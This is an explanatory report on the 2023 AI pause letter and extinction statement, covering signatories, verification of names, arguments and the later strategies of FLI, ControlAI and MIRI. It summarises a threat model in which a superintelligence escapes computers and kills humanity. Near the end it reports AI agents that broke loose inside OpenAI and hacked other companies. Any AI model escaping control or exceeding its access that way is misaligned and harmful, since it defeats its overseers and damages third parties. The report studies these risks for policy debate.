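# AI safety leaders and the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement: who signed, who declined, and what their groups did next

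## The two texts and who signed them

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofit organisations published short texts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and invited people to sign them. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. It is often called the pause letter. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the "Statement on AI Risk", often called the extinction statement, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority.

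Public attention to AI rose sharply in the months before the pause letter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a newer model, GPT-4, in March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter, and rival companies were rushing out their own products. Safety organisations, a small field of mostly nonprofit groups outside the large labs, work mainly on reducing risks from AI. They had worried for years that very capable systems might escape human control. Twice within ten weeks, their leaders had to decide whether to sign a public text, usually one written by someone else, and they did not all make the same choices.

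### What FLI and CAIS wrote

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, has staff in the United States and Europe and works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

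The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI models more capable than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the work. The protocols had to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market.

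FLI also listed seven things that it wanted developers and policymakers to build in parallel:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
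- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

None of these seven measures depends on the pause. A reader could favour all of them and still think a six-month pause pointless, but could not sign the letter without also endorsing the pause.

Critics found the central request vague. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI replied in the Future of Life Institute FAQ that most researchers accept total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The letter does not give a figure for this threshold.

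FLI also left the length of the pause open, since six months was a minimum. It wrote elsewhere in the letter that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and it set no date for this. The blogger thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, welcomed the letter overall but thought this burden of proof was close to a ban in practice. He also disliked that FLI grouped propaganda and lost jobs with the prospect of nonhuman minds replacing humanity, since the two kinds of worry call for different remedies. Somebody could have signed because of only one kind of worry.

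The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a much shorter text. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, on a level with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to any lab or government, no deadline and no policy. CAIS wrote in a short preamble that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and to have everyone know, and know that others knew, how many experts took those risks seriously. In a later newsletter, CAIS described its statement as an attempt to establish consensus about risk, and FLI's letter as a call for a pause in training.

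This difference affected who could sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. All three ran labs of the kind that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked to pause, and they could sign the center's statement without changing any training runs. None of them is among the roughly 110 prominent signatories that FLI named in the PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

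### False names, checks and totals

The pause letter's list of signatories is less reliable than the extinction statement's. FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and people began adding false names before the official release. Early versions of the list included Xi Jinping, the leader of China, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, neither of whom had signed.

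The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then stopped adding names for a while. An early copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which a reader pasted into an online discussion group, has a notice above the names that the list is on hold because of high demand. thezvi attributed the delay to concern about fake signatures. Both explanations may well be right. By 31 March, FLI reported that it had improved its process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not specify how many names that covered.

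The best evidence for whether a particular person signed is the PDF that FLI produced on 5 May, six weeks after the date on the letter and well after the clean-up. The early copy is weaker evidence because it lists several professors twice, and one entry far down the list has the same credentials, word for word, as the former US senator Timothy Wirth. A second early copy, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), on a careers blog, has a Meta employee in a place where the first copy has nobody, so the list was evidently changing between copies. FLI's current rules for its open letters are stricter. FLI says every published name goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review, and it marks a signature as verified only after direct contact or a public declaration by the signer.

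The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had an easier task than FLI and seems to have handled it in a better order, verifying signatories before publishing their names. On the day of release, it told the press that it had verified them through email confirmation or personal contact. An email check proves only that somebody controls an address, not who that person is, but it would stop most pranks of the kind that FLI suffered.

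Published totals for the pause letter vary widely, mostly because people counted at different times. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in *Fortune* on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. An FAQ published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on the same day as the Reuters report cites "over 1800 CEOs and over 1500 professors", which implies a much higher total. FLI calls the FAQ a live document and may have added those numbers later, or it may have counted names it had received but not yet displayed. An FLI PDF gives 27,565 signatures as of 5 May, about 87 percent of the 31,810 now shown on the letter's page.

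A figure of more than 50,000 has also circulated. It is higher than FLI's latest count, so the passing of time can't explain the difference. It most likely includes the duplicates, jokes and unconfirmed addresses that FLI later removed, though this is a guess. FLI itself publishes a figure of 31,810.

### The leaders on each list

The people in the table led or helped lead different kinds of groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. Conjecture is a company in London. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical research, and in 2023 it also housed a team that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Among the smaller groups, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports university researchers, the Cooperative AI Foundation funds work on cooperation between AI systems, Epoch measures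 trends in AI, AI Impacts studies forecasts and expert opinion, and SaferAI works on risk management. Redwood Research and FAR AI do technical safety research.

For the pause letter, "yes" means the name is in FLI's own PDF, and "yes, early copy" means it appears only in a copy of the signatory list from the letter's first days. For the extinction statement, "yes" means the name is in the Internet Archive's copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, saved on 31 May 2023, a day after the release. "No" means the person publicly refused to sign. "Not found" means only that the name is missing from these lists.

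| Leader | Post in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President, FLI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre | Executive director, FLI | Yes | Yes |
| Connor Leahy | Chief executive, Conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, MIRI | Yes | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder and senior research fellow, MIRI | No | Yes |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer, later chief executive, MIRI | Not found | Not found |
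| Dan Hendrycks | Executive director, CAIS | Not found | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Director, ARC | Not found | Yes |
| Beth Barnes | Head of the evaluations team, ARC | Not found | Not found |
| Andrew Critch | President, BERI; chief executive, Encultured AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sawyer Bernath | Executive director, BERI | Yes, early copy | Yes |
| Lewis Hammond | Acting executive director, Cooperative AI Foundation | Yes, early copy | Yes |
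| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Yes | Yes |
| Jaime Sevilla | Director, Epoch | Yes, early copy | Not found |
| Richard Korzekwa | Director, AI Impacts | Yes, early copy | Not found |
| Katja Grace | Lead researcher, AI Impacts | Not found | Yes |
| Siméon Campos | Founder, SaferAI | Yes, early copy | Not found |
| Buck Shlegeris | Co-founder, Redwood Research | Not found | Not found |
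| Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR AI | Not found | Not found |

Eight of the nineteen are on both lists, and FLI's PDF confirms that six of those eight signed the letter. Other sources support some of the signatures. thezvi noted at the time that Leahy and Soares had signed with reservations, and *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from CSER in Cambridge, links to a BBC interview in which Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he signed.

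The five entries that rest on an early copy are less certain, because FLI was still removing false names then. They are probably genuine, though. Pranksters chose heads of state and famous scientists, and had little apparent reason to forge the signature of a small foundation's acting director. Bernath and Hammond also signed the CAIS statement two months later, which makes their earlier signatures more believable. Campos appears in both early copies, but this adds little evidence because both come from the same web page.

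Yudkowsky is the only person in the table with a documented refusal to sign. He was glad others were signing the letter but thought a six-month pause was far too short.

It is unclear whether Hendrycks and Christiano signed the letter. Neither is in FLI's PDF or in the early copy, but both lists are incomplete, so their absence doesn't show that they declined. The early copy holds between one and two thousand names, a small fraction of the 31,810 on FLI's counter. The PDF is a selection, and it omits all five of the leaders whose names appear only in the early copies. There is some evidence that Hendrycks was sympathetic. The letter's first footnote cited a paper of his, and when Reuters asked the researchers FLI had cited for their reactions, several objected, while Hendrycks stood by the letter's contents. His support doesn't show that he signed, and neither does the citation, since Tegmark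 told the same reporter that citing someone did not mean that the person endorsed the letter. There is no comparable remark from Christiano in those weeks, so he can only be listed as "not found".

The same caution applies to the statement. The archived CAIS page showed several hundred names, with the best-known people near the top, and a button for more. Sevilla, Korzekwa and Campos may have been further down, and so may Barnes, Shlegeris, Gleave and Bourgon, who are missing from both lists. A leader could be absent because they refused, were never asked, or signed after the date of the copy.

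People signed both texts as individuals, and the posts beside their names served mainly to identify them, so a director's signature doesn't establish the organisation's position. The CAIS list identifies Tegmark as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with no mention of FLI, and places Ó hÉigeartaigh under a different Cambridge programme from the one on the pause letter. At AI Impacts, the director is on one list and the lead researcher is on the other. FAR AI's chief executive is on neither list, but one of the group's research engineers signed the pause letter in its first days.

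## Demanding a pause: the Future of Life Institute and Conjecture

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, then president and executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), thought that the big AI labs were in a race that none of them could leave on its own. In their view, a lab that stopped training larger models would lose ground without making the world safer, because a rival would build the dangerous model instead. In its FAQ on the letter, FLI guessed that the labs would like a pause, and argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone".

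How much outside pressure this argument calls for depends on what the labs want. If each lab would gladly stop once it was sure the others had stopped too, a public promise that outsiders can verify might be enough. But if each lab would prefer to keep going while the others stand still, since it would then win the market, every lab has a reason to break its promise, and probably only a government can hold them all to it. FLI's letter provided for both situations by calling for a voluntary pause first and a government moratorium if that failed. The evidence that the labs would stop if the others did was thin in 2023, and much of it was Tegmark's own report of private conversations.

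FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming the work. The example is encouraging but imperfect, because the biologists of 1975 were mostly academics and were not in a large commercial race.

### Why people signed

A small 2023 study gives some idea of how far the signatories shared FLI's reasons. Two young computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 37 expert signatories in interviews and questionnaires. Most interviewees agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected a pause nor argued for one. Many were most worried about something other than human extinction, such as misinformation, job losses, people's attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few companies. All the interviewees thought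 labs were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast.

Some signatories hoped that the letter would give cautious companies a public justification for slowing down, which is close to FLI's argument about the race. Others doubted that such ambitious developers would take the opportunity. People also signed to hurry regulators along and to improve public understanding of AI.

The 37 people in the study, about one in 860 of the names on FLI's counter, were all experts, and those who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not. The published summary also gives no counts for "many" and "most", so readers cannot estimate from it what share of signatories wanted a pause. The study does show that some well-informed people signed a demand for a pause without particularly wanting one.

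### Objections and FLI's replies

Several researchers whose work FLI had cited in the letter complained to Reuters that it put speculative future harms ahead of harms AI was already causing. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported a similar complaint and linked the letter to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. FLI answered that the two concerns were compatible. It listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its present concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American work on AI risk standards.

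This reply is a fair description of FLI's work, and several of the letter's seven parallel measures, such as liability and watermarking, would help with present harms. But it doesn't defend the pause as well, because a pause would have left existing products on the market and done little for anyone they were harming.

The choice of six months also looked arbitrary. FLI conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said that a pause could help build the political will for them. It told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. But the letter set six months as a minimum, and this reassurance would no longer have held if the labs had extended the pause until the governance work was finished. Tegmark later gave a different answer on China. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter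 reflects on its impact*, that lobbyists exaggerated the problem, because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a company that builds something it can't control.

Some people who worried about extinction had a more specific objection. OpenAI seemed to be well ahead in early 2023, so a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would mostly have restrained one company while the others caught up. That might have made the race closer when it resumed. FLI replied that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the critics agreed and were arguing about which situation would make such a system more likely.

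FLI bundled many policies with the pause and said it was fine that signatories would disagree with parts of the letter. The total number of signatures therefore can't serve as a count of support for the pause itself.

### The result after six months

No lab paused. In its spring FAQ, FLI had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope", but in September Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. FLI could hope for a pause without expecting one, but it is much easier to call the letter a success if its main goal was discussion.

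The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. In the same release, however, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

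Some effects can be traced to the letter because the people involved referred to it. Jones (2023), writing in *Don't Look Up!*, an FLI newsletter, reports that the letter prompted twelve members of the European Parliament to call for a global summit and for special rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The leaders of three international standards bodies cited it when they invited industry and civil society to work on technical standards. Members of a US Senate subcommittee discussed it with witnesses at a hearing on AI in defence. FLI also said that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and culture, had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. All of these examples come from FLI, which had an interest in finding them, but they are specific enough to check.

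The link is much weaker for the rest. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the letter can at most have influenced later drafts, perhaps through those twelve lawmakers. The White House meetings, most of the hearings and the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in some cases after the extinction statement. Any of these could have prompted them. The polls show that many people were worried, but without comparable polls from before March, they don't show that FLI changed anyone's mind. The letter probably made the subject more respectable, as Tegmark says, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the products that alarmed people in the first place.

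### From a pause to a prohibition

In April 2023, during the six months the letter had proposed for a pause, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief on steps regulators could take to make powerful AI safer. The Future of Life Institute (2023) supported the extinction statement the day CAIS released it and added a list of policies, which the statement lacked. The list included international agreements on high-risk AI, modelled on the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

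By September 2023 FLI had changed its demand for a pause. It now wanted developers to register large concentrations of computing power, and to prove that their systems were safe in order to get a licence before deployment. Tegmark compared this to the way American regulators approve drugs. He told The Guardian that agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause", since a lab would have to wait until it could meet them. The length of the pause would then depend on how long the safety work took, instead of being set at six months.

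Most of FLI's next steps were ordinary lobbying for this kind of regulation. In October 2023 it published a joint letter on licensing with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Tegmark gave evidence to a Senate forum on AI. When senators published a plan for AI legislation the following May, Tegmark (2024) applauded it in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* as a step towards reining in a profit-driven arms race.

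On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to mass signatures with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. FLI said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose the race to develop superintelligence, which is close to CAIS's aim for its 2023 extinction statement.

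FLI was asking for less than before, in that a lab could comply while training models far stronger than GPT-4, provided they fell short of superintelligence. But it was also asking for much more, because the stop has no end date and might never end. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition on safety better than the one on public support, since a system could be safe and still lack that support. The short statement also leaves open who would judge the consensus, and how a regulator could tell before a training run that the result would be superintelligent.

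FLI released an opinion poll with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95 percent includes people who are undecided or want only modest rules, so the relevant number is the 64 percent.

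Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, all prominent signatories of the pause letter, also signed the statement on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had signed only the extinction statement in 2023, joined them. Among the heads of safety organisations, Tegmark and Aguirre launched the statement for FLI, and Nate Soares of MIRI supported it, although thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares would have written a different one. FLI now counts 134,015 signatures from experts and the general public, more than four times the total for the pause letter. An earlier count included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

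The coalition widened further in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. The organisations that endorsed it in their own names included FLI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Few specialise in AI. Such an endorsement is better evidence of an organisation's position than its director's signature on the 2023 texts. By then FLI had also started a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation, so its strategy no longer relied mainly on the authority of scientists.

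### Leahy, Miotti and ControlAI

Connor Leahy of Conjecture signed the pause letter with reservations. He did not necessarily share all of FLI's reasoning, but he was willing to demand a pause in public. Conjecture also attacked responsible scaling policies, in which developers promise to stop or add protections if their models reach set danger thresholds.

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, took this approach further by founding ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. ControlAI is separate from Conjecture and does not have to sell AI products. It has stayed close to FLI's position and endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside FLI and the protest group Pause AI.

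In September 2025 Leahy and Miotti were both among the first signatories of another appeal, which urged governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Leahy as chief executive of Conjecture and Miotti as founder and chief executive of ControlAI. It is uncertain whether Leahy still runs Conjecture in December 2026, or how active the company is. The same list includes Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, neither of whom appears on the available lists from 2023. Their absence from those lists was therefore not due to a general objection to signing appeals about AI.

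### Calls from inside the labs

In 2026 the AI labs themselves began to discuss slowing down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic published a post about this in early June and urged companies to consider slowing or pausing development. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had recently loosened its own safety policy. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers wanted Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and the labs were coming to agree that none of them could slow down alone.

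On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, while Amodei and Altman had signed only the extinction statement.

These calls support the premise of FLI's 2023 argument, since the labs were now saying openly what Tegmark had reported from private conversations. But FLI had wanted every lab to stop at once, above a stated level of capability and for a minimum period, whereas "pacing" means slower progress, which a lab can favour without halting any particular training run. The staff petition was more cautious still, asking for the means to slow down in case the world needs them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes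 a response in which OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

FLI was friendly at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's June post recalled that nobody had heeded the 2023 letter, but Aguirre, by then president and chief executive, said that the labs' change of tone should give everyone hope. By 24 September he wanted more than words. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and then listed what he thought every country should impose at once:

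- licences that companies must obtain both before developing a system and before releasing it
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

The halt is the item in this list closest to the 2023 pause, but FLI now wants to stop a way of developing AI rather than all models above a certain size. It also wants governments to enforce the halt from the start, whereas in 2023 it first gave the labs a chance to arrange a pause themselves.

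FLI's most recent position is harsher. On 18 November, before Anthropic's initial public offering, it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The critics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Tegmark signed as FLI's founder and chair, and Soares as president of MIRI. CAIS joined as an organisation, as it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

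This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's explanation from 2023. If no company can pause alone, then a lab that fears the race but stays in it is doing what he said it would, and condemning one lab won't change the incentives of the others. But the signatories also have complaints that the race doesn't excuse. They say Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

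## Asking for more than a pause: Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

FLI took two and a half years to move from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition with no end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wanted an open-ended stop from the beginning. On 29 March 2023, he explained in an essay for TIME why he had not signed the pause letter. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it".

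### The argument in TIME

FLI's letter warned about AI that could compete with humans. Yudkowsky was more worried about AI later becoming smarter than humans. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear when, so he thought a lab could cross a critical line without noticing.

He expected a superintelligence built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. Developers can't interpret the enormous arrays of numbers that make up the networks they train, and they don't know how to make such a system care about people. An AI without that care could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. It would not stay inside computers for long, since it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and start building things in the physical world.

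More than 60 years passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long, or about 30 years. A six-month pause would cover about one sixtieth of that. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed at the first real attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He saw no plan for doing this. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

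The 30 years are a loose analogy, since the time it took to make AI capable is a poor guide to the time it will take to make it safe. But the argument works for any period much longer than six months. Yudkowsky was also a little hard on the letter, since six months was only the minimum it asked for, though most people took it to be the full length of the pause. If he was right about how hard it is to make AI safe, the labs could not have met the letter's safety standard for decades, and a pause that lasted until they met it would have been close to what he wanted.

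In place of the pause he proposed a halt, which would have no end date, with these measures:

- a worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, which governments would lower as algorithms became more efficient
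- tracking of every GPU sold
- willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of this. In a note he later added to the essay, he called it a last resort and said he expected everyone to die.

### Soares and the weaker demand

Two months later Yudkowsky signed the extinction statement. This was consistent with his call for more than a pause, because the statement doesn't propose any measures. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the organisation was "especially pleased" with the statement, which focused on existential risk in words that policymakers and the public could easily understand.

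Nate Soares signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The available account of his reasons is second-hand and very short. thezvi reported that Soares thought the letter was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough, and that he agreed more with Yudkowsky's essay. So the two men seem to have held similar views of the danger and the remedy, and to have differed over whether to sign a letter that both thought asked for too little.

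There is a reasonable case for signing and for declining. A weak demand can be a first step. thezvi granted that a six-month pause would achieve little directly but thought it would lay the groundwork for coordination. Labs that had stopped together once would know that it was possible, and outsiders would have some practice checking on them. People who wait for a text they fully agree with may also never sign anything.

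But a weak demand can mislead, because people judge the size of a problem partly by the size of the remedy experts ask for. Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard about the extinction risk, they often said that perhaps nobody should build such AI. He found this reaction saner than most of what he had heard in 20 years, and he did not want anyone to answer it with a six-month moratorium. Signatories might also come to regret signing. If the labs had developed new protocols during a pause and declared them sufficient, a critic who had signed the letter would have had to explain why they weren't.

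The two sides disagree about whether small agreements lead to larger ones or replace them. No lab paused in the spring of 2023, so events then couldn't settle the question. The two approaches also helped each other to some extent, since Yudkowsky's essay begins with the letter and probably gained some of its readers because of it.

### How the essay affected readers

The essay was TIME's most-visited page for a week, according to Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that autumn. It also came up at a White House press briefing.

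There is some evidence of how it affected readers. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested seven articles and videos about AI risk on 350 adults in the United States, 50 for each item. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching. In one, they had to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, which showed whether they thought of AI without prompting.

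After reading Yudkowsky's essay, 48 percent of the group showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Only the item from The Economist did better, at 52 percent, a difference of two people in groups of 50. The average probability that readers gave to extinction rose by about 11 percentage points, the largest rise for any of the seven items. Their concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

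*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, the second part of the Existential Risk Observatory's results, covers attitudes to a pause. After reading the essay, people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 1.5 points out of 10, which tied with a CNN interview with Stuart Russell for the largest increase. This measures whether people would vote, not which way. Support for a six-month pause by the labs was highest after the Russell interview and a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus, at 54 percent each. Both interviews argued for a pause. Across all the items, average support rose from 24 to 39 percent.

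The groups were small, the Observatory questioned them immediately afterwards, and it reports no control group that read something unrelated. Still, the results suggest that a very bleak essay can alarm readers without putting them off the subject. They can't show whether Yudkowsky persuaded anyone to support a worldwide halt, because the Observatory asked only about a pause.

### MIRI turns to policy

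MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research push had largely failed.

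MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) dates the next change in strategy to mid-2023. When Bourgon announced it publicly in early 2024, he listed three objectives. Policy work would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and communications work would explain MIRI's reasons to a broad audience. Research would continue, but probably at a lower priority than the other two. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reports that Bourgon's promotion and Soares's move to president coincided with the new strategy.

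Bourgon attributed the change partly to lower hopes for a technical solution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, which suggested there was less time. He was also more hopeful about persuading people, citing the response to the TIME essay, the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the extinction statement, which he quoted. He did not list the pause letter, although Soares had signed it. The statement seems to have mattered to MIRI much more as a sign that other people would now listen than as a promise by the MIRI leaders who had signed it.

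Even so, Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but less unlikely than the alternatives. If there was too little political will for a halt, MIRI would settle for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. One colleague disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research, including technical work that regulators could use for safety standards.

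As a result, MIRI closed its Visible Thoughts Project in May 2024. The project had offered more than a million dollars for a new kind of data set, meant to train models to show more of their inner workings. By then, MIRI's new Technical Governance Team was sending comments to American agencies and the United Nations.

Malo Bourgon (2023) had already taken the case to Congress in his *Written statement* for a Senate forum on 29 November 2023. He recommended an office with the power to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In the meantime, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, and the new AI Safety Institute could stop a project that posed an unacceptable risk. He thought voluntary promises such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy could not withstand the financial incentive to keep going. He also pointed out that President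 Biden's executive order on AI clearly required developers to report the tests they ran, but left it unclear whether they had to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In an anniversary post with the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio among the people who praised the book, and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. Such a range of admirers is useful to a group that needs support from both American parties, though praising the book does not commit anyone to the remedy it proposes.

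Two months after the book, MIRI published a draft of the agreement it wanted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. The draft keeps the substance of the 2023 essay but is easier to imagine in a negotiation, and much of its detail is about how governments that distrust each other could check on each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

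By late 2026 the AI labs were talking about slower progress, but MIRI still wanted a halt. The anniversary post describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents are good evidence for Yudkowsky's point that developers can lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since these agents were far less capable than the AI he has in mind.

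### Objections to a halt

Enforcement is the most practical difficulty. A country or company that cheated could gain a lot, and thezvi conceded that he knew of no way for governments to enforce a lasting ban without "nightmares". MIRI proposes controlling the chips. Bourgon argued that computing power is the main hard-to-obtain ingredient of advanced AI. Governments could therefore register advanced chips, keep them in a limited number of monitored data centres, and use export controls to deny them to countries outside the coalition.

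This is plausible for the largest training runs. It becomes harder as algorithms improve, because a dangerous system would need fewer chips. Yudkowsky would keep lowering the ceiling to deal with that, but it would eventually reach hardware that many people own, and policing that hardware would be much more intrusive. The ban on dangerous research in Scher and colleagues' draft would delay this by slowing the improvement of algorithms. It would also restrict what scientists may study, which will make it unpopular.

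Another worry is that chips would pile up during a long halt, and that AI would then advance suddenly and dangerously when training resumed. A halt that ends only when development is safe avoids part of this problem, but the risk would still be serious if the agreement collapsed early.

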